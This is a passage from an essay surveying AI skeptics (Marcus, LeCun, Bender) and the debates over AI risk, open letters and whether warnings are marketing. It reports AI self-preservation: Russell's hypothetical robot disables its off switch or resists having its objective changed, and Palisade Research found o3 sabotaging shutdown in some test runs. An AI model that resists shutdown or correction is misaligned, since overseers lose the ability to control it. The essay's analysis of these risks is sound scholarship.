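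Together, the three arguments give some reason to think it less likely that anyone will build a humanlike mind. But they are not independent as arguments that AI is safe, because each needs the same added assumption, that a machine without a humanlike mind cannot defeat people. If that assumption is false, none of the three shows that AI is safe.

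## 2018 to 2025: Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, similar doubts and opposite policies

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun both think that people will eventually build machines as capable as humans, but that large language models alone won't be enough. Many AI researchers have similar doubts. When the AAAI asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone could reach human-level intelligence, the vast majority said no.

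Marcus is a cognitive scientist and an emeritus professor at New York University, where LeCun teaches computer science. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. Both men testified to US senators in 2023, when Marcus asked for regulation and LeCun argued for open research.

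At first Marcus and LeCun disagreed about the technology too. When Marcus published a long critique of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) in 2018, LeCun replied on Twitter that it was "mostly wrong". In 2023 Marcus wrote that he agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

### Marcus and the missing symbols

In this debate, a symbol is a sign that stands for something, and a rule is an instruction for handling symbols, whatever they stand for. For example, the equation *y* = 3*x* + 2 gives 11 when *x* is 3, and it works just as well for a number nobody has tried. Ordinary software consists of such rules. A neural network instead learns from examples and may go wrong on a case unlike any of them.

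In the early decades of AI, many researchers wrote by hand the rules their programs followed. That works for logic and arithmetic, but nobody can write down rules for recognizing a cat. The computer scientist Doug Lenat tried to write rules for common sense. His project, Cyc, began in 1984 and now holds more than 25 million statements, such as "a daughter is a child". It also includes the statement that people love their children, which is not true of everyone. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, called the attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

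Marcus doesn't want to go back to hand-written rules. He wants "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine rules with networks. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, lists three things that he has called indispensable since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*:

- variables, like *x* and *y*, and operations that apply to any value of them
- structured representations, so that "horse rides astronaut" reliably means something different from "astronaut rides horse"
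- records that keep individuals apart from kinds, as a database does

Marcus warned in 2001 that a network without the third would overgeneralize and might, for example, credit a particular professor with a book she never wrote, because professors like her write such books. People now call these mistakes hallucinations, and he predicted them two decades before chatbots made them familiar. This is the best evidence that he understands how networks fail, but it doesn't show that only symbols can fix the problem.

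Marcus usually asks a model simple questions and publishes its failures. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 a prompt in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. The model's answer was seventeen. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2022 with "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs". He was right about questions like this one, since today's chatbots answer seven.

A harder test had a similar history. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat reported asking GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's formal language. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The answer amazed Lenat's team until they read it closely and found that it had the date touching the blue object. Models now write long working programs in languages where such a mix-up would usually stop the program from running. Both failures were real, but Marcus took the failures of particular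 models as signs of a limit on the whole method.

Better evidence for hybrids comes from experiments that compare them with networks alone on the same task. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built a hybrid to answer questions about a scene, such as whether the rubber object was behind the green one. A network recognized the objects, and rules, which are easy to state for this task, produced the answers. She told *Nature*, where the *Scientific American* article first appeared, that a network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her hybrid needed a tenth as many, and it reached 92% with a hundredth.

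### The quarrel over Python

By July 2025 Marcus thought he had won the argument. AI companies had started letting their models write and run programs in Python. He counted these models as neurosymbolic because Python is a system of symbols and rules, and he quoted François Chollet in support.

One of his examples was a crossword grid. ChatGPT, apparently without running any code, drew the grid on the left. OpenAI's o3, which could write and run a program, produced the one on the right.

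```
S T A R T        T R A S H
T R A C E        R E P A Y
A C O R N        A P P L E
R E A C T        S A L O N
T E N T S        H Y E N A
```

ChatGPT's answer listed REACT as the fourth word down in its grid, but that column spells RCRCT, and the second and third columns aren't words either. In o3's grid, all five words read the same across and down.

His other example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple made language models solve it without code, and the models broke down at about eight rings, where the shortest solution takes 255 moves. Another group let models such as o3 write code and got much better results. Marcus also pointed to a graph from the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It showed that on a hard exam, extra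 training brought smaller and smaller gains, while tools raised the score a great deal.

Marcus made the same case in April 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he wrote that Claude Code's core was largely one big IF-THEN structure with 486 branch points, and that the agent was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

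Critics thought he had redefined victory. A commenter in *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, wrote that if a Python tool counted, the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022, and that the essay looked like a surrender. This is unfair to Marcus in one respect. He had written in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many, and Hinton had dismissed exactly that. Hinton compared hybrid AI to adding electricity to a gasoline engine when one could build an electric car. (Hybrid cars sell well.)

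But the critics had a better point than the one about definitions. In these systems, the neural network decides that a program would help, chooses the variables and writes the code. Python only carries out the instructions. A person who does better with a calculator has not shown that brains can't handle numbers, and most people would slip somewhere in 255 moves without pencil and paper. Marcus replies that models write good code only for problems like those in their training data. That was a fair description of many failures in 2025, but in the same month as his essay, OpenAI reported that an experimental language model had solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing out its proofs in ordinary language without any tools. (Marcus could say that such models search through many attempts, and he counts search as a symbolic technique. At that point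 it becomes hard to say what would count against him.)

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning expert, still rejected the whole approach. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he had argued that methods that use more computing power to search and learn keep outperforming methods that build in human knowledge. He told *Nature* in 2025 that adding a hand-made symbolic element was "probably a mistake". Stockfish, the best chess program, is evidence against his view, because it combines a neural network with an explicit tree of legal moves.

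Marcus was right that tools help and that Hinton was wrong to rule them out, but he has not shown that networks can't reason without them. His claim of success matters more for the argument about safety. If AGI needs hybrids, and companies have begun to build hybrids that work, then his theory now gives less reason to think that AGI is far off. He denied that AGI was close because he thought attaching Python to a language model was only a first step.

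### LeCun and the missing world

LeCun doesn't think symbols are the missing part, and he has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between him and a Google executive, sets out what LeCun thinks is missing. He has "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain, although he dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialized.

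He mainly objects that language models have no "world model", meaning something that predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A person about to pull the bottom book out of a pile can foresee what will happen and choose another way. With a world model, a machine could try out actions in its head and search for a sequence that leads to its goal. He says a pure language model just produces one word after another. Some newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, which he regards as a very primitive kind of search.

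LeCun also thinks experts can never supply answers to every question people might ask, so a model that seemed brilliant will look stupid on a question slightly different from those it trained on. Marcus says much the same.

LeCun spent years on the obvious remedy, training models to predict video as language models predict text, and found it much harder than predicting text. A language has a limited number of words, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. LeCun points out that scientists avoid this problem by ignoring most of the detail. For example, they can use the gas law *PV* = *nRT* to predict the pressure in a tank without tracking individual molecules.

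His proposed design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), tries to learn what to ignore. It has an encoder *E*, which turns an observation *x* into a short summary, and a predictor *F*, which uses that summary and an action *a* to predict the next summary. In simplified form, training makes this error small:

$$\text{error} = \lVert F(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

If the encoder gives every observation the same summary, the prediction error is always zero, but the machine has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and avoiding it is the main difficulty. So the training must also push the encoder to keep as much information as it can.

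Once the machine can predict, it can plan. It looks for the actions that minimize

$$\text{cost} = \text{distance from the goal} + \text{penalties for breaking guardrails}$$

The second term is LeCun's answer to the safety problem. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, he believes objectives and guardrails can keep such a machine under control.

His diagnosis has held up less well on planning than on the physical world. By the end of 2025, agents built on language models could finish programming tasks that take a person several hours, which requires planning of some kind. But no robot could yet reliably make dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

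### Coffee and the off switch

LeCun's best-known argument against fearing AI doesn't depend on any of this. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made it in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published by *Scientific American* in September 2019, when few people had heard of language models. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. They argued that intelligence doesn't produce such a drive any more than horns do. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and among elephants it is the males who fight for dominance. AI did not evolve, they argued, so it has no survival instinct unless somebody gives it one. They allowed that superintelligent robots might fight World War III, but thought the robots would remain under human command.

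This is risk skepticism with hardly any capability skepticism in it. It led to a long argument on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves. Stuart Russell replied with a miniature version of his argument about the off switch. Suppose that a robot's only reward is 1 point for fetching coffee, that a person nearby will switch it off first with probability *h*, and that it has a button that disables the person. Then

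$$\text{leave the person alone: } 1 - h \qquad\qquad \text{press the button: } 1$$

The robot scores higher by pressing the button whenever *h* is above zero, although nobody programmed it to value its survival or to dislike people.

LeCun answered that nobody would build such a machine without safeguards. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. That was true, he wrote, "but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone as long as *c* is bigger than *h*. Zador added that people might retaliate, which also makes pressing the button less attractive.

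LeCun is right that one extra term solves the problem in the example, but the designers have to think of that term, and it penalizes only the behavior they anticipated. A robot that loses points for disabling people could still lock the door to the room with the switch without losing any. Zador gave an example himself when he suggested that a very powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that this was one of the things he wanted to prevent.

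They then argued about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, after it noticed bad effects. Russell took this as proof of his point, because a rich company full of experts had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun took it as proof that people correct their mistakes, and noted that engineers had fixed the problem when early jetliners lost their wings.

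By the end of their debate, LeCun and Russell agreed on a good deal. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective and that people must therefore be able to change it. He said they still disagreed about the risk of building a powerful system with a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable". Russell's coffee example shows how that could happen. Changing the robot's objective would stop it from fetching coffee, just as switching it off would, so a capable enough machine has the same reason to resist both. LeCun's best reply is that early versions would be too weak to resist, and that engineers would learn from them. This depends on how quickly machines improve, and neither man had evidence about that.

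Bengio, who moderated, thought LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take even that risk with everyone's lives. Bengio also worried that somebody greedy or foolish might leave out safeguards even if they existed, a concern LeCun never fully answered. LeCun had suggested that specialized police machines could defeat any rogue AI, but Bengio pointed out that when one neural network evaluates another, its judgments tend to be biased, and the other network learns to exploit the bias.

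LeCun also said that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine, they were debating the sex of angels. By 2025 researchers could at least run experiments. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, gave language models a series of math problems, warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished, and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Nobody had deliberately given it a survival instinct. Perhaps it had learned that finishing tasks earns rewards, as in Russell's example. Or it may have been imitating humans, who did evolve a survival instinct and who wrote the text that language models learn from. LeCun and Zador's essay overlooked that possibility. The test was artificial and o3 couldn't have done any harm, but the result counts against the claim that such behavior appears only if somebody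 builds it in.

### Marcus: unreliable and therefore dangerous

Marcus had doubted superintelligence for years, but the doubt didn't reassure him much. In an early *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in Nelson's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots*, Marcus wrote that superintelligent machines wouldn't arrive soon, but that nobody yet had any way to foresee or regulate what would follow.

In March 2023 Marcus signed the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. He had reservations about the details, but he wanted the field to slow down and work on making AI trustworthy. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, he wrote that he and Hinton disagreed about symbols, about whether networks understand anything, and probably about how close AGI was. They agreed about the danger, and Marcus called for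 an international agency for AI.

Marcus didn't sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He told the news agency AFP, in an interview that Hürriyet Daily News carried, that the extinction scenarios weren't concrete enough. He could imagine criminals using AI to manipulate a market, a government mistakenly blaming Russia, and the dispute leading to nuclear war, but he didn't know whether even that would kill everyone. He also asked why people who believed in existential risk were working on AI at all. That is a fair question for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who signed the statement, but less so for Hinton, who also signed and had just left Google.

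Two weeks earlier, Marcus had sat beside Altman at a Senate hearing. He asked for a safety review, like the one new drugs go through, before companies release AI to very large numbers of people. He also asked for an agency that could monitor systems after release and recall them. Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* reported that both men favored a new agency. Marcus also wanted public money for safety research, and in an exchange that HygoNews reposted, he said the money should cover both short-term and long-term safety.

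Marcus's case for regulating language models because they are unreliable depends on the assumption that companies and governments will give them power anyway. Otherwise their faults would limit the damage, because nobody relies for long on a tool that keeps failing. He had evidence for this assumption, since a startup called Adept raised $350 million in 2023 to let language models operate almost any software. Some harmful uses also work despite frequent errors, as when a swindler sends a million messages, fools one reader in ten thousand, and has a hundred victims.

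He also has to assume that rules would do more good than harm, which he argued less fully. The pause letter did not fit his own worry well, because it covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, and GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot already alarmed him. And if language models do not lead to AGI, pausing them would not delay it. A pause might even bring AGI closer by freeing money for the research that Marcus thinks could lead there.

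Marcus raised his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI in 2025, but didn't change his view of the technology. In May he thought extinction was extremely unlikely, because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. In July, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put the chance at about 3% because of Elon Musk. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk had said that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. His company had been unable to stop Grok from praising Hitler, and the US Defense Department had begun to use the model. Marcus feared that such a powerful and incautious person might spread a badly controlled AI across the world. He still called Grok "a long way from AGI".

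The earlier formula, *p* × *q* × *r*, leaves out this danger because *p* is the chance of AGI. With a 5% chance of AGI and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it comes, the risk from AGI is 0.5%. Marcus's 3% estimate is six times as high, and it concerns machines he considers mediocre. His figure is a guess, and one product launch is weak evidence for such a large change.

That September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Marcus reviewed it for the *Times Literary Supplement*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short post about the review, he noted that the physicist Max Tegmark had called it the most important book of the decade and that the *New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. Marcus took a position between the two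 and advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In December, Axios reported that he was still calling language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI. The phrase implies that he expected AGI to arrive eventually, and he wanted a much stronger solution to the problem of control before it did.

### LeCun: open research and later rules

LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on September 19, 2023. According to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*, he argued for "the rapid and free exchange of ideas", including open-source code and trained models. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds AI Hearing* (2023), says he also wanted governments to agree on common standards. He accepted regulation of AI products, according to The Decoder, but objected to regulating research and development.

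One reason was timing. He told the *Financial Times* that October that it was premature to debate existential risk before anyone had a design that could learn as well as a cat. The other was power. In a post that autumn, which *Regulate Us!* reproduces, he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. If fear of AI led to a ban on open research, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI", and he called that outcome a catastrophe. (Meta, his employer, gave away its language models, so it had a commercial interest in keeping this legal. LeCun had favored open research for much longer than that.)

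LeCun's worry about concentrated power would be just as reasonable if AGI were five years away. His point about timing does depend on the technology, but his view of language models isn't enough to support it. He also has to assume that no other method will produce dangerous AI before his own does, and that people will see it coming early enough to write the rules then, as Oren Etzioni hoped when he proposed his canaries. Finally, he has to assume that rules about products are enough, although a machine like Russell's could cause trouble inside a laboratory before anyone sold it.

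LeCun also has to assume that everyone able to build such a machine will install guardrails that work. The Decoder reports that he took calls to regulate research as an insulting suggestion that AI developers are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. But one such person is enough to justify rules for laboratories, as Bengio had said in 2019, and in 2025 Marcus thought he could name that person.

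LeCun had not softened his position by October 2025, when The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that Hinton and Bengio had signed a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, had recently called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it, and had described language models as a dead end.

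LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and became executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. "Advanced machine intelligence" is his term for machines that understand the physical world and plan as animals and people do. He expects people to remain in charge of these machines, much as professors direct research students who may be cleverer than they are. In 2019 he had told Russell that there was little to discuss because nobody had a good design for a machine that pursues an objective in the real world and finds its own strategies. He is now trying to build one, and if he succeeds, his argument against alarm will depend on the machine's guardrails.

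## 2023 and 2024: open letters, and the charge that warnings are marketing

In 2023, people who doubted AI's abilities had to decide whether to sign public warnings about its dangers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop.

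The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The institute also asked for new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic. More than 30,000 people signed. (The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 on its website, while a study of the signers puts the number at over 50,000.)

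The institute gave its reasons as questions, asking whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, replace humanity, or take control of civilization. Only a very capable machine could replace humanity, but a much less capable one could produce propaganda. So someone who thought language models were shallow could sign out of worry about propaganda, or refuse because the institute had described current systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Gary Marcus signed. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru attacked the letter, although the institute had cited their paper in it.

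### The paper in the footnotes

The institute cited "Stochastic Parrots" among the research showing that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Gebru complained that the letter's backers "basically say the opposite of what we say" (AFP, *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics*, Mail & Guardian, 2023). Bender called the letter "just dripping with AI hype". She wrote that the risks were about powerful people, oppression, and damage to the information that everyone relies on, and had never been about AI being too powerful.

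Gebru was right about that sentence. The institute had used her and Bender's work on the dangers of programs that understand nothing to support a claim about programs that rival people. But both sides wanted to slow the race to build ever larger models, for different reasons. Bender told her followers that the paper had warned of a "headlong" rush to larger language models, according to VentureBeat, and the institute wanted to stop what it called a "dangerous race".

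Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper and had overseen ethical AI research at Google, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4. Sam Altman, whose company the pause would have affected most, also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause.

She also objected that the institute treated questionable ideas as given, and so promoted a story about AI that benefited its supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated xAI, a rival to OpenAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk wanted to slow down the competition, and said that Musk had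 no part in drafting the letter. His reply answers a charge against the institute but doesn't explain why Musk signed.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut also objected to how the institute had used her work. She had argued that existing AI could make nuclear war and other existential threats worse by influencing people's decisions, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Unlike Bender, she connected present-day AI with existential risk, without forecasting AGI.

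Other critics objected to the letter's proposed remedy. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, said that AI products needed regulation and audits, and that slowing AI down arbitrarily would not make them safe. The European Union was already well advanced with an AI law, which the letter did not mention.

### The people who signed

The press treated the signers as one camp. To find out what they actually thought, two MIT students wrote to 143 early signers for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They chose the first hundred with public email addresses and added nearly everyone from MIT. Thirty-seven responded, and 21 of those gave interviews.

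Almost no one in the sample had signed the letter in the hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. They signed anyway because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention, and because everyone in the sample thought companies were moving too fast. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter might give cautious companies "some cover".

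Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority of the people they spoke to did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, though they don't give a count. Most worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the release of systems that nobody understood "just bad engineering". Samuel Tenka, a PhD student at MIT, thought that AI was nowhere near human cognition but that in many jobs "it just needs to be good enough". James Koppel, however, worried most about existential risk, and argued that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, nobody should build it.

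This was a student project that reached only early signers and had a response rate of 26%. People who disagreed with parts of the letter may also have been keener to explain themselves. The sample can't show what share of the 30,000 signers feared extinction, but it does show that people could sign without fearing it. Vardi and Tenka signed even though their view of the danger was closer to Bender's than to Koppel's. They differed from Bender mostly in their willingness to accept the letter's wording.

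### Twenty-two words

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks on the same scale. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several people who wrote standard textbooks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

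The Columbia Journalism Review explained that the statement was so short because the signers didn't necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a long list of policies would have diluted the message. This also meant that a company could sign without promising to do anything. Meyer (2023), in the *Fortune* column *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought this was "a big draw" for executives. He wrote that the statement "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" and avoids any action that could limit what the companies do next.

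This time, concern about propaganda or lost jobs was not a reason to sign. Marcus did not sign, and Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms that companies were doing "in the name of 'A.I.'" and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Some people with other causes did sign, including the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Meyer asked him whether he might be taking attention away from the climate. McKibben said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

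### The marketing argument

Meyer's remark is a short version of the marketing argument, the claim that warnings of powerful, dangerous AI serve to advertise the companies that build it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had made the charge against the pause letter, which he suspected would "benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate". New Lines Magazine put it in the title of an essay that spring, *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's research institute, DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to a man who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't want. (He also told the magazine that most of the signers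 meant well.)

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who warns that AI could wipe out humanity implies that it is enormously powerful, or soon will be.
2. Investors and customers pay for powerful technology, and governments ask its makers for advice.
3. So the warnings benefit the companies that build AI.

People who make the argument usually also want to conclude that companies issue the warnings because they profit from them, or that the danger isn't real. Neither follows from the three steps. People can profit from fear of a real danger, as locksmiths do from fear of burglars.

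The argument that warnings are marketing doesn't depend on doubt about AI's abilities, but that doubt makes it much more attractive. People who think AI may soon be very powerful can simply suppose that Hinton and Altman say so because they believe it, while people who think language models only parrot their training text need another explanation, and marketing is a plausible one.

This is clearest in *The AI Con*, a book that Bender published in May 2025 with the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. They describe language models as "synthetic text extruding machines". They argue that "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to solve humanity's problems, both help to sell AI because both believe it is immensely powerful and inevitable. If that belief is false, this is a shrewd account of how two groups came to spread the same mistake.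 But it gives no independent reason to think the belief is false, so a reader who doubts the book's account of language models has little reason to accept the rest.

The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford co-founded, made a version of the charge that depends less on anyone's motives. Its June 2025 report *Artificial Power* has a chapter on the "AGI mythology", which it calls "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI is about to cure diseases or decide which country dominates the world, then objections about electricity, wages or monopoly seem petty, and companies can ask for almost anything. Executives can use the argument this way whether or not they believe in AGI. AI Now also doubts that AGI is close, or even well defined, but its complaint would still partly apply if AGI were close, because somebody would still have to pay for the electricity.

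### What the companies gained

There is good evidence that talk of dangerous AI has helped AI companies, though critics don't always cite it. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, had done more than anybody else to speed up AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This very strongly supports the third step of the argument. It also shows that warnings can help AI companies even when the person giving them wants the opposite, as Yudkowsky did.

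OpenAI drew wide attention in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam. Some researchers accused it of a publicity stunt from the start. Nine months later, OpenAI released the model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The lack of misuse doesn't show that OpenAI had been insincere, because it would also have wanted to be careful if it was honestly unsure.

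It is less clear that companies need to talk about AI's dangers to sell its power. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* (2024), David Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, pointed to Altman's claim that AI would "solve all of physics". He called such predictions "load-bearing", because they bring in money that nobody has to give back if the predictions fail. That is a persuasive account of how companies raise money, but Altman's prediction was optimistic. When Anthropic was looking for investors in the spring of 2023, its pitch, according to TechCrunch, was that its models could automate large parts of the economy and that the companies with the best models might soon be too far ahead to catch. Such claims can impress investors without any mention of extinction. Oil companies didn't advertise their product as a possible threat to civilization, and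 warnings of that kind frighten customers and attract regulators.

Meta does not fit the argument easily. It was also building large language models, yet its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was publicly dismissing the fear as nonsense. If warnings sell AI, Meta was giving up free publicity. A defender of the argument can plausibly reply that reassurance suited Meta, which gave its models away, just as alarm suited OpenAI. But then companies have had commercial motives both to warn and to reassure, and those motives are not evidence of which position is right.

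A better test is to see which warnings the heads of companies were willing to sign.

| Statement | What it asked of AI companies | Company heads who signed | Company heads who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque (Stability AI) | Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing specific | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Musk, Meta's leaders |
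| Call to ban superintelligence, 2025 | Don't build it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it | | Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) |

Futurism's *Steves Unite* reports who did not sign in 2025, and describes Altman's silence as striking because he had signed a warning before. Mostaque withdrew his support for a six-month pause within hours of the letter's publication. Musk, as a newcomer, had less to lose from a pause than OpenAI did. So the leaders of the biggest laboratories signed only when they had nothing to lose by it, as we would expect if the warnings were marketing.

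It is also what one would expect from people who are frightened and stuck in a race. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies had no interest in destroying the world, but that none trusted the others to stop. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show that an executive's signature is poor evidence of danger, because executives had reasons to sign or not that were unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

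### Warnings from people with less to sell

The marketing argument is hardest to apply to people who warned about AI before there was anything to market. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might at some stage take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine they can't stop in time had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning and signed both of the 2023 statements, brought up Wiener when the MIT students interviewed him. Barto explained that a system finds whatever scores best on its goal, and nobody knows beforehand what that will be. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, so neither can have invented this worry, though they may have found it useful.

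People who gave later warnings also made sacrifices. Meyer noted that Hinton avoided criticizing any company while Google employed him, and that he left in spring 2023 before he began to speak about extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the arrangement became public, OpenAI let former employees keep their shares. Both men were still worried in late 2025, when Obsolete interviewed them, along with Bengio and Stuart Russell, for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

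In the summer of 2026, 1,376 engineers and other experts at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked for slower development until people could be sure of controlling AI. At least a quarter did so anonymously, according to the Deseret News (2026). Staff who thought their employers would welcome the request as advertising would have had little reason to hide their names. Many AI employees are also paid partly in shares, which a slowdown could make less valuable.

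All of these groups have some financial interest in the debate. Safety organizations depend on donations from people who fear AI, and researchers need grants. The critics have a financial interest too, since Bender, Hanna and Marcus all sell books about AI hype.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much a motive matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. The figures for how likely each person is to warn are invented.

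| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if AI is dangerous | Chance if it isn't | New estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who profits from warnings | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Employee who loses by speaking out | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| The same employee, if sincere mistakes are common | 30% | 15% | 33% |

The critics are right that the executive's warning is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't push the estimate below 20%. It would do so only if executives were more likely to warn when AI is harmless than when it is dangerous, and nobody in the dispute showed that. The skeptic's better reply is in the last row. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, but people can give up a great deal for a mistaken belief. To find out whether he is mistaken, one has to examine the arguments about AI itself.

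### Newton's two camps

In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer, the newsletter he runs. He had just been to a conference in Berkeley where engineers, safety researchers and officials discussed AI's dangers, and he noticed how little they had in common with the critics he read online. He sorted critics into two camps. People outside the industry mostly held that "AI is fake and sucks", while people who built or studied AI held that it was "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the second camp.

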